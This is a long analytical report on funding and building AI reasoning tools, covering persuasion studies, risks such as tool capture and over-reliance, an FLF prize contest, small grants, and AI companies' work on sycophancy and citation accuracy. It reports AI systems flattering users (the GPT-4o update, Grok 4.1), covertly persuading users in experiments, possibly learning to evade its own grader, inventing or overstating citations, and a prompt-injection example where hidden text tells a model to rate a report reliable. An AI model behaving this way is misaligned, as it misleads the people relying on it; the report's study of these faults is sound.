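The evidence that AI can persuade is strong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved it.

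| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, who had chosen the topics and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

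AI's advantage came largely from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote almost 300 words at a time and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a debater's speed and length, it made about 12 claims and only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, so rhetoric highlighting, which flags overheated language, might flag the humans more often. Provenance tracing is better suited to AI persuasion because a tracer checks claims one at a time, however many there are. Forethought similarly argues that some of these tools favour the defender because provenance is hard to fake, although politicians may switch to subtler language to escape the highlighter. Hackenburg and colleagues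 did not test whether a tracer would have protected anyone.

AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. About four and a half months after the conversations in the donation experiment, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect any effect on giving.

The participants had also agreed to discuss a policy at length, which people seldom do with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested persuasion in more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), with a grant from Coefficient Giving. They built a chatbot, let American voters get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever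 the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller one can't be distinguished from zero. The chatbot had a chance to persuade in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the subject mentioned. Repetition didn't seem to help. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it few, but their opinions moved no further.

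The result is reassuring about general chatbots, but less so about reasoning tools. People consult a fact-checker or a briefing tool about the questions on which someone might want to mislead them, so ordinary use of the tool provides the opportunity. A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to this case. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect in the eight-week trial, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

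### Power for whoever runs the tool

If millions of people trust one reliability tracker, its owner can damage a reputation by changing a setting. AI companies already have a similar power. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed because the insertions were so clumsy. Hackenburg and colleagues add that equal access to AI wouldn't remove this power, because the supplier could still decide which positions its models will argue for.

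Whoever controls a captured tool could also use it to discredit critics. Forethought observes that Scientology treats psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy, and a dishonest tracker could similarly give its critics low scores. Forethought expects unreliable public figures to attack honest trackers and perhaps launch rival ones. Voters might then see two trackers that each describe the other as fraudulent, and have no easy way to tell which was right.

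The designers' main replies are to publish the methods, let users adjust them and distribute the tools widely. Outsiders can also audit the tools. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so an auditor can ask it the same question every week and look for changes. This works well for a public fact-checker but less well for a briefing tool that reads a minister's email, because no auditor can reproduce the answers the minister sees.

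Rose Hadshar (2026), a researcher at Forethought, argues that the tools would do more to prevent concentrations of power than to cause them. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* is a short note that deliberately presents only the favourable case. Hadshar writes that control of information has played a large part in coups and in the decline of democracies. A leader who wants to weaken the courts usually needs votes in parliament or in a referendum, and would struggle to get them if people understood their own interests. Judges and legislators respond to public opinion, so they would also find it easier to resist such a leader.

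The tools could help even if only some people used them. Journalists could use automated research to expose a power grab, and lawyers and economists could give better advice. Hadshar adds that people can build these tools without new laws, so the work could continue even if governments and AI companies became hostile to reform.

Hadshar accepts that understanding isn't always enough, because a government might be strong enough to ignore the public or might conspire with powerful companies. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, very fast AI progress could itself erode people's ability to see what is happening and act in their own interests. People would then have to learn which tools to trust at the time when that was hardest to judge.

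If control of information decides coups, as Hadshar argues from history, a single trusted source of truth would be an obvious target for an aspiring autocrat. That is a reason to prefer several competing tools to one excellent one, even though competition makes it harder for each to reach the scale that Forethought wants. Grok's behaviour shows that a supplier can change a model's answers. It is still conjecture that anyone could capture a trusted reasoning tool and use it to turn a whole country's opinion.

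### Users who stop checking

Users have less reason to check a tool the more often it is right. Forethought warns that people who rely on AI to think for them may lose the ability to think critically. They may also keep trusting an early, flawed tool after a better one appears. That complicates the advice to start early so that a tool has time to build a reputation, because users can come to trust a tool more than they should.

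The persuasion experiments support part of this worry. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate with how strongly people felt their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation was only 0.05, so people hardly noticed the inaccuracies. They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Users may also keep trusting and using a tool after they notice a problem with it. In the eight-week trial, people whose chatbot was secretly arguing with them rated it slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, and were less willing to recommend it. But the two groups trusted their chatbots about equally and sent about the same number of messages.

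Forethought responds by designing tools that inform a decision without making it. Its briefing tool would lay out the options and mark uncertain points, and its forecasting tool would warn users about subjects on which it has a poor record. Microsoft also says that novices often rely on AI too much, and it suggests adding some friction, such as questions that make users reflect. It concedes that too much friction frustrates people and that they ignore it when there is too little. Developers will also be reluctant to add friction if a rival's tool is effortless.

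None of this evidence shows that people lose skills, because neither group of researchers measured how well participants reasoned unaided before and after months of using AI. The ministry could run such a test on its own staff. It could ask 40 analysts to trace ten statistics by hand, give 20 of them a provenance tracer for six months, then take it away and ask all 40 to trace ten more by hand. If the analysts who had used the tracer did worse than the others, they would have lost some skill. To measure over-reliance separately, the ministry could also plant a few errors in the tracer's output during the six months and count how many the analysts caught.

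### Tools that help small groups collude

People can also coordinate for bad purposes. Forethought lists price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots, and worries that AI companies could work together against everyone else's interests. Small groups with clear interests already organise more easily than the public does. Forethought notes that tyrants have often limited people's ability to form networks for this reason.

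The danger is clearest for confidential monitoring, in which an AI auditor examines one party's private records, answers agreed questions for the other, and then deletes the data. Three synthesiser manufacturers could use it to prove to one another that they had all installed screening software. They could also use it, in almost the same way, to fix prices. Price-fixing agreements often collapse because members can secretly offer discounts, but the auditor could confirm that nobody had, without any firm showing its accounts to a rival.

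Forethought gives three reasons for going ahead. The benefits could be very large, since rival AI developers may be unable to act cautiously without such agreements. Someone else will probably build the tools anyway, with less thought for the risks. And some versions, such as facilitation done in the open, look hard to abuse. Forethought still calls it an open question whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and says it has seen no convincing analysis of which versions are best.

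The paper offers no experiment on collusion, so both this danger and the claim that the benefits outweigh it are supported only by reasoning. The argument that somebody will build the tools anyway justifies work on safeguards, but it is a weaker case for a grant that mainly makes confidential bargaining available sooner, because price-fixers would get it sooner too. A funder could reduce the risk by funding only auditors that send a regulator the list of questions they have answered. The manufacturers' accounts would stay private, but the regulator would see that someone had asked about discounts.

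## Small grants and prize contests, 2025 and 2026

In 2026 FLF held a contest to build parts of a provenance tracer and the surrounding software it would need. FLF asked for ways of using AI to produce "reliable, trustworthy knowledge bases". An entry could win for progress on a single component, because FLF did not expect anyone to deliver a complete system. Entries were due on 19 July, and FLF announced more than $200,000 in awards on 1 October.

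The contest was a step towards what FLF calls the *epistemic stack*, layered software that gathers sources, records how their claims relate and helps people assess them. Goldhaber and Sourbut sketched the idea in *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, which they wrote in a personal capacity while they were colleagues at FLF. They wanted to improve the sources people already use, such as Wikipedia and AI advisers.

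### A claim about eggs, layer by layer

Suppose a nutrition adviser at the health ministry reads the headline "An egg a day raises your risk of heart disease by 12%". The study and all its figures are invented.

*Ingestion* turns disorganized sources into something people and software can reason about. The software traces an article to a press release and then to the study. Researchers had asked 40,000 adults what they ate and followed them for 15 years. Of every 1,000 people who ate an egg a day, 112 developed heart disease, compared with 100 among those who rarely ate eggs. That is the 12% increase in the article's headline, but only 12 extra cases per 1,000 people over 15 years. The software saves both figures with the study's date, authors and sponsor. It also finds a published critique and the authors' reply.

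*Structure* records how these pieces relate, including who made each claim, what supports it and who disputes it. The headline combines two claims, that people who ate eggs had more heart disease and that the eggs caused it. The study supports the first. The researchers wrote that eggs were "associated with" heart disease and the newspaper changed this to "raises", so the record shows that the newspaper introduced the causal claim. The critique is attached to the second claim, because the critics point out that the egg eaters also ate more bacon. They calculate that the difference shrinks to 3 cases per 1,000 after allowing for processed meat and blood cholesterol. The researchers reply that eggs may cause heart disease by raising cholesterol, in which case allowing for cholesterol hides part of the effect.

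*Assessment* is deciding what to believe, or what to look into next. If the adviser gives the original figure a 30% chance of being right and the critics' figure a 70% chance, she should expect 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.7 extra cases per 1,000. The argument about cholesterol could change her answer by several cases, so she should read about that next. She can ignore a complaint that the researchers miscounted a few dozen participants.

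FLF suggests keeping the layers separate so that the results are easier to share. A cardiologist who trusts the study more than the adviser does can use the same record and reach a different conclusion. The next person to investigate eggs can add to the record instead of starting again.

But the structure is less neutral than this suggests. Somebody chose heart disease as the outcome instead of deaths from any cause. The record also leaves out what people would eat in place of the egg, and a sugary cereal might be worse. A reader who disagrees with these choices can't fix them by assigning different probabilities at the end.

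### A disputed case, a settled one and a vague one

FLF gave entrants three cases to work on and warned that it would judge the tools on other difficult cases as well.

The first was the origin of COVID-19. In early 2024 Rootclaim's founder, Saar Wilf, and Peter Miller debated the question for more than 15 hours, with $100,000 at stake. Two expert judges ruled decisively that the virus had spread naturally from animals. FLF chose the case because the record is unusually rich but very hard to use. Six independent Bayesian analyses of the same evidence gave answers that spanned 23 orders of magnitude.

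An analyst using this method starts with the odds between two theories and multiplies them by a number for each piece of evidence, based on how much better one theory explains it than the other. Disagreements over these numbers multiply too. If two analysts consider ten pieces of evidence and differ by a factor of 200 on each, always in the same direction, their final odds differ by a factor of about 10²³. A good map of the evidence could show which few numbers cause most of the gap and whether either analyst counted one fact twice, though it wouldn't make them agree.

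Rootclaim blamed its loss partly on the format, which it said favoured the debater who had memorised more. The complaint is plausible for a debate of that length, though a losing side has an obvious reason to make it. A shared knowledge base would reduce the advantage, since both sides could look things up.

The second case was whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. FLF regards the question as essentially settled, and wanted tools that show what the reassuring answer depends on and where it is weakest. The best-known argument is that cosmic rays have hit the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the collider produces. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably move fast enough to pass straight through the planet, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Physicists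 answer that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones, and these stars still exist. A useful tool would lead a worried reader to this second argument.

The third case asked whether eggs are good to eat. To answer that, a reader first has to decide for whom, in what quantity and compared with what. FLF thinks choosing the right questions can be more than half the work on topics like this, and that many more important debates have the same problem.

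The three cases test for different faults. A tool that always presents two balanced sides would do passably on COVID-19 but make the black-hole danger look like an open question, while one that always gives a firm verdict would do well on black holes and badly on eggs. A method tuned to one case would probably do badly on another.

### How FLF judged the entries

Entries had to beat what an off-the-shelf AI research product or the coding agent Claude Code could produce. This standard rises as these products improve, so an entry that met it at first could later fall short. FLF's *Judging Criteria* also included whether a method would improve as models did, which favours entries that can use new models over those that compete with them.

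After epistemic uplift, judges considered six more criteria. They asked whether the method worked on other topics, whether other teams could build on its output, and whether it improved with more computing power or contributors. They also asked whether its creator had explained it clearly, whether the method resisted attempts to mislead it, and whether the entry taught them something about the problem. An entry could reach the top tier by doing very well on a few of these.

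Entries could win prizes in three tiers: $5,000 to $15,000 for "promising" entries, which made a real but mild improvement or offered useful partial work, $15,000 to $35,000 for "strong" ones, and $35,000 to $50,000 for "transformative" ones. FLF preferred a few large awards to many small ones, and estimated that anyone who won $50,000 would have a 75% chance of being offered further paid work.

Judges would give each entry about ten pages' worth of attention. Entrants could submit a knowledge base of any size, but had to tell the judges which parts to look at. This is reasonable for busy judges, but it lets entrants hide the weak parts of a large collection. Judges also tried each tool themselves, which partly made up for this. Under the criteria, they would prefer a rough prototype with a clear method to a polished one whose method nobody could follow.

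Entrants could send in a plan by 21 June, four weeks before the deadline, to find out whether they seemed on course for a prize. This was an easy way to spare people a month of unpaid work on something FLF didn't want.

FLF also expected to use the tools itself, and said that good work could influence how it spends millions of dollars a year. This is an advantage, because many reasoning tools have no committed user. But FLF also sponsored the contest and chose the winners, so a prize is better evidence that a tool suits FLF than that anyone else wants it.

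### HowTruthful, one of the winners

Bruce Lewis won $5,000, the smallest award on offer, for HowTruthful, a program that shows one statement with a truthfulness rating from 1 to 5 and lists the arguments for and against it. Each argument has its own page, rating and further arguments, so a reader can keep clicking until they reach something they can judge. The adviser could start with "Eating an egg a day causes heart disease", open the argument about bacon, rate it, and return to the main statement.

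As Lewis (2026) recounts in *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest*, HowTruthful existed well before the contest and had no AI. Lewis wanted people to decide for themselves what was true and rejected every idea for adding AI. Lewis reconsidered because FLF's layers separated assessment from the tedious work before it, which involves cutting an essay or video into single statements, connecting them, and rewriting each so that it makes sense alone. For instance, "It raises the risk" becomes "Eating an egg a day raises the risk of heart disease."

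Lewis entered a set of instructions that let a user's own AI agent do this work. The agent can take a statement from a YouTube video and link to the moment when the speaker made it. The user can correct the result and still assigns all the ratings. Lewis kept the instructions out of the HowTruthful website, so people who don't want AI involved can use the site without it.

In their published comments, the judges wrote more about the interface than about the AI. They disagreed about the interface, which some found "charming and appealing in its minimalism". FLF called disagreement "a theme" of the judging. The judges also wanted "a bit more meat on the backend", because the entry worked only with opinions stored on the user's own device. This was a serious fault because the contest was meant to produce knowledge that other people could extend.

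Lewis concluded from the comments that "the UI [user interface] is the thing", but the panel was divided, so the support for that is weak. The comments do suggest that judges found it hard to separate how well a tool helps people reason from how pleasant it is to use, even though FLF had told them not to reward polish.

Since the contest, Lewis has added a way to publish a private opinion with its whole tree of arguments in one click. Users can also copy someone else's tree and rate it differently. Publishing requires a $10 annual subscription, so the prize equals 500 subscriptions. Lewis also valued the encouragement, having sometimes wondered whether anyone else cared about the idea. About 200 people joined the contest's online chat, and some still discuss their work there.

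Lewis would presumably have kept developing HowTruthful without FLF's prize, but the contest seems to have led Lewis to add the AI part, having ruled out AI until then. The prize announcement and FLF's description of the problem had this effect before FLF had paid Lewis anything.

### Nine prototypes in a day

In early 2025, before any of FLF's programmes, Elicit and the funding platform Manifund held a one-day hackathon on reasoning tools. Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* describes nine projects that participants built in about eight hours. About 40 people attended, and three winners shared $10,000.

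One winner, Symphronesis, finds comments that dispute something in an article on the discussion forum LessWrong and highlights the disputed passages. This is a small version of the structure layer, since it attaches each objection to the passage it disputes. One person at the event regretted that Symphronesis worked on LessWrong, which already supports this kind of discussion better than other sites.

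Another winner, built by Panda Smith and Charlie George, looked for errors serious enough to justify withdrawing a scientific paper. It used only a paper's contents, ignoring outside information such as its authors' reputations. Smith and George tried it on 100 papers, and Smith was surprised by how many problems it flagged. Manifund praised them for testing it on more than one or two convenient examples. Not every flagged error is real, so someone would have to check with specialists before accusing an author.

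The third winner, Squaretable, helps with decisions. A language model suggests options, the factors that matter, and a score for each option on each factor. Ordinary arithmetic then produces the totals. Suppose the health ministry is choosing between compulsory and voluntary screening of DNA synthesisers:

| | Safety | Ease for researchers | Total if safety counts 60% | Total if safety counts 50% |
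|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory screening | 8 | 4 | **6.4** | 6.0 |
| Voluntary screening | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | **6.5** |

The minister can see that her choice depends on a small difference in how much she values safety. She still has to trust the scores of 8 and 5, and Squaretable's maker didn't seem to think the model's results were very good.

The organisers acknowledged several shortcomings. The event produced fewer than the 15 to 20 projects they had hoped for. Two of the three prizes went to teams from Elicit, one of the hosts, and few people came from outside the organisers' circle. The judges saw short demonstrations and had little time to use the tools, which favoured good presenters. Manifund also saw no clear way for the projects to reach users afterwards.

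Elicit's Andreas Stuhlmüller opened the event by asking how anyone would know that a tool improved people's thinking, instead of just being "a fun UI with knobs to play with". Eight hours was too short to answer that question, but long enough to show that a working prototype no longer requires a large grant. Stuhlmüller said that much of the programming had consisted of describing a project to an AI coding tool and telling it to continue.

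### Ninety-day grants from Cosmos and FIRE

The Cosmos Institute and FIRE have a $1 million pool, partly in computing credits, for AI that helps people seek the truth. At the usual maximum grant of $10,000, that would pay for 100 projects. Cosmos also funds work on human autonomy and scholarship, and presents finished projects from all these programmes together. The latest round closed on 26 July 2026, a week after FLF's deadline.

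One finished project, Priori, shows an AI model's answer alongside the choices behind it, which the user can change as settings. If the minister asked a model to summarise the objections to compulsory screening, it might put the manufacturers' costs first, leave out the smallest laboratories and adopt a reassuring tone without telling her. With Priori, she could see such choices, ask for the laboratories' objections first and compare the two summaries. Like any explanation from a model, the list of choices may leave out the one that mattered most, and users may assume that the list is complete.

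Priori's developer is now working with another grantee to study how the tool affects people's autonomy, and has accepted a Cosmos fellowship to continue the research. If the study compares people who use Priori with people who don't, it will be more informative than the prototype alone.

TLM-1 is a language model that learns to predict both the content of a text and when it was written. Its developer trained it on American English from 1990 to 2019. It can detect changes in meaning, such as "cell" shifting from biology towards telephones. This could help a provenance tool interpret the words in an old document by what they meant at the time. A leading computational linguistics conference accepted a paper on the model in 2026.

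Thought Refractor turns a text into tables, flowcharts, timelines and other diagrams, so that readers can see the structure of an argument in several ways. Its maker has since founded Wondering, a company that uses the same technique.

A fourth grantee studied *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for an AI model in a document it will read. The grantee traced the problem to models confusing the roles of different speakers, and found ways to detect when a model is vulnerable. A machine learning conference accepted the paper. The work is directly relevant to the epistemic stack because software that reads thousands of strangers' documents gives attackers many opportunities. For example, a lobby group could hide a sentence in its report telling the model to rate the report as reliable.

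Cosmos Institute mostly reports the papers, companies, talks and further positions that followed its grants. Those are good results for grants of $10,000 or less. They show that Cosmos found capable people, some of whom may go on to build widely used tools, but not whether readers understand an argument better after Thought Refractor turns it into a flowchart. Cosmos also chose these projects as highlights, so they are probably better than the typical project it funds.

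### What each kind of funding buys

The schemes differ in how much they pay, how long they give people and who loses if a project fails.

| | Money | Time | Who bears the cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathon | $10,000 among three winners | 8 hours | Participants, but they lose only a day |
| Cosmos grant | Usually $1,000 to $10,000 | 90 days | Cosmos, and any grantee who also works unpaid |
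| FLF contest | $5,000 to $50,000, for winners only | As long as the entrant can spare | Entrants |
| FLF fellowship | $25,000 to $50,000 per fellow | 12 weeks | FLF |

Fellowships cost the most per project. Longterm Wiki lists 30 fellows and more than 25 projects in FLF's 2025 programme, which would put total stipends at $750,000 to $1.5 million, or up to about $60,000 a project. Each fellow received $2,100 to $4,200 a week and could work full-time. A Cosmos grant of $10,000 over 90 days comes to less than $800 a week, which few people in San Francisco could live on, so Cosmos is mostly paying for part-time work or for work that a university or employer already supports.

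Prizes can look even cheaper. Suppose 60 people each spend four weeks on a contest and 15 of them share $200,000. The funder gets 240 weeks of work at $833 a week. At the midpoint of FLF's stipends, the same $200,000 would buy 64 weeks from fellows. The contest produces almost four times as much work for the money because the 45 people who win nothing work a total of 180 weeks without pay.

Some of the 240 weeks would also be worth little to the funder. Several entrants might build nearly the same tool because they cannot see each other's work. Others might submit work they had already finished. If half the work was old, the contest would still have produced 120 new weeks, almost twice as many as the fellowship. The funder can accept that waste because it pays the same amount however many people enter.

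The unpaid work also limits who can take part. One person who replied to FLF's announcement was considering a short sabbatical to work on such tools, but said 19 July was too soon. Lewis could enter fairly easily because HowTruthful already existed. Prizes therefore suit people who need a reason to adapt or finish existing work. Someone with a good idea and no savings needs a stipend. Gordon Brander, who started building Deep Future during FLF's fellowship, may have needed one.

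Contest entrants who lose may not learn why. A judge in an earlier contest, described in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, apologised for having had time to comment on only some of the winning essays. A fellow building the wrong thing, by contrast, can find out in casual conversation within the first few weeks. FLF gave its entrants some of the same benefit, at little cost, by offering early feedback.

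Funders can combine these approaches by giving many people small grants first and then paying the best of them to continue. Suppose a funder has $200,000, and one idea in five would lead to a useful tool if someone worked on it properly. It could give five people $40,000 each and expect one useful tool. Or, for the same total, it could give ten people $8,000 each for prototypes and then give the best three $40,000 each to finish. The second plan produces more only if the funder can choose well. If it chooses at random, the three finished projects will yield 0.6 useful tools on average. To match the first plan, it must choose well enough that one in three of the finished projects succeeds.

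The case for starting with cheap prototypes depends on whether funders can recognise a tool that helps people reason. The evidence that they can is not very encouraging. The hackathon's organisers thought their judges had rewarded good demonstrations, and FLF's judges disagreed about interfaces. FLF could find out how good its judges are by spending an extra $10,000, equal to 5% of its prize money, on a randomised trial of a winning tool. That would pay 100 people $100 each to take part.

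## What AI companies built themselves, 2025 to 2026

By December 2026 AI companies had done some of the work that the funders expected them to neglect. They sold research assistants that cite their sources, trained models to flatter less, and published tests of political bias. Some of this was a by-product of general progress, since a model that can search the web can also look for evidence. Companies also built some tools specifically for this work, and in other cases they measured a fault in their own models and published the score. A funder has no reason to pay for a by-product, but a published score can leave plenty of work to do, since the fault still has to be fixed.

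### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of why an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several scores at once, including scores for correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they reduced the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

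OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and a few expert testers said the new version "felt" slightly off. But the automated test results looked good, none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

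Users, AI experts and former executives quickly criticised the new version, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison recalls that several journalists contacted him about the story. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

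The episode supports the funders' claim that user ratings reward flattery, because the worse model did better in the test most like a market test. It is weaker evidence about whether customers eventually reject a flattering model. OpenAI reversed the update within days, before many people would have cancelled a subscription. The flattery was also blatant, and OpenAI might have kept a milder version.

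### The tests that followed

OpenAI promised to treat faults such as sycophancy and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when users liked the new model. By August 2025 it was also training against sycophancy. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and rewarded the model for low scores. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040. In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones.

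These are large improvements over a GPT-4o that OpenAI had already repaired, but the card gives only the relative fall in real use. If one response in ten had been sycophantic, a 69% fall would still leave about one in 32. OpenAI also trained the model using the same kind of score it used to judge the result, so the model may have learned to avoid what the grader detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, similarly accepts that subtler sycophancy is a large improvement for now, but warns that users will find it harder to recognise.

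In October 2025 OpenAI added tests of emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut poor responses to distressed users by 65% to 80%. OpenAI reported at release that the next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse on mental health conversations than the October version but still better than the August one.

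xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, followed a less steady path. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out, and published one in August. In November it released Grok 4.1, whose sycophancy score had risen from 0.07 to 0.19 in one mode and 0.23 in the other. The figures come from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), and The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggests that training for empathy may have made the model too eager to please. xAI had measured the problem and released the model anyway.

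By April 2026 xAI was penalising harmful tendencies, including sycophancy and overconfidence, during training, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) reports a sycophancy rate of 0.04%. The test behind that figure only checks whether the model abandons a correct answer when a user confidently states a wrong one, so a model could pass it every time and still tell a minister that a bad plan is excellent.

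Anthropic, the earliest to start, began testing its model Claude for sycophancy in 2022, before Claude's first public release, according to *Anthropic's comprehensive anti-sycophancy program and evaluation results* (2026), a summary of the company's own account. It later released Petri, a free tool anyone can use to test and compare models.

Anthropic also looked for sycophancy in real conversations. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated grader on about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

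Anthropic concentrated on relationships, the subject of roughly a third of the sycophantic conversations. For the new training data, its researchers invented scenarios based on the ways people push back, had Claude write two answers to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them. To test the next models, they took real conversations in which an older Claude had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them from the middle. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of this came from the new training data, because much else changed between the models. The graders were also Claude models, which may share the blind spots of the models they graded.

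Coefficient Giving had expected companies to leave mild sycophancy alone, but Anthropic looked for it in private conversations that journalists would not have seen. None of these tests measures whether people made better decisions after talking to the less flattering model.

### Research assistants and their citations

Research assistants are the closest thing AI companies sell to a reasoning tool. Google introduced Gemini Deep Research in December 2024, and OpenAI introduced Deep Research in February 2025. A user asks a question, and the assistant searches the web for several minutes, reads what it finds and writes a long report with links.

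A citation can fail because the page doesn't exist, the page doesn't support the sentence, or the report draws a stronger conclusion than its sources justify. Outside researchers have measured all three failures.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked whether the links worked. If a link was dead, they searched for the page in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, and counted the link as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, OpenAI's assistant invented 3.5% of its links and Gemini's invented 13.3%. The archive misses some pages, so a few of these links may once have been real. Gemini's assistant also gave far more links, about 113 per question compared with 41 for OpenAI's. It had one of the top quality scores on the benchmark that supplied the questions, so a developer who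 trusted that benchmark would have had little reason to look for invented links.

Rao and colleagues then wrote a free link-checker of 83 lines and let three ordinary models use it while answering. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Coefficient Giving had expected companies to fix crude errors like these unprompted, but in this case three academics showed how to remove most of them.

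AI research tools can cite working, relevant pages that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models in their own research agent and had another model compare each cited sentence with its source. For the leading models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the cited claims.

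Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77%, while its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 54%. GPT-5.2 scored 59% and GPT-5.4 scored 48%. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4.

The method is strict and probably makes the models look worse than they are. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a model can lose marks for a sentence the citation wasn't meant to cover. But strictness alone wouldn't explain why the same model did so much worse when it searched more. The result counts against the expectation that general progress will fix citations without further effort.

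Another failure can survive even when every link supports its sentence. Suppose one study finds that screening software catches 95% of dangerous requests in their original form, and another finds that it catches 60% of disguised ones. A report that cites both and concludes "Screening software reliably stops dangerous requests" has dropped the finding that matters most to the ministry. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. They extracted the main conclusions from each report and had one AI agent search the cited documents for support and another search them for limits and contradictions. A model then scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). These are the results on the largest of their four sets of questions, counting a score of 3 or more as overstated and 4 or more as severely overstated:

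| System | Conclusions overstated | Severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

QUEST and DR Tulu, open research agents with specialised methods of searching and reasoning, did no better than Claude with an ordinary web search.

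Singha Roy and colleagues suggest that assistants overstate partly because they don't read enough. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. But it also had some of the best scores, so reading habits can't explain most of the difference between systems. Gemini's assistant cited the most documents and wrote the longest reports. Within any one system, though, reports with more citations were hardly more overstated than those with fewer.

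Assistants also leave out sources they could have shown. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and found that between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by pages the assistant had retrieved but not cited. Claims that no retrieved page supported were less accurate than the rest. A company could therefore help users considerably by marking these unsupported claims, using search results it already has.

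### Political bias and admitting ignorance

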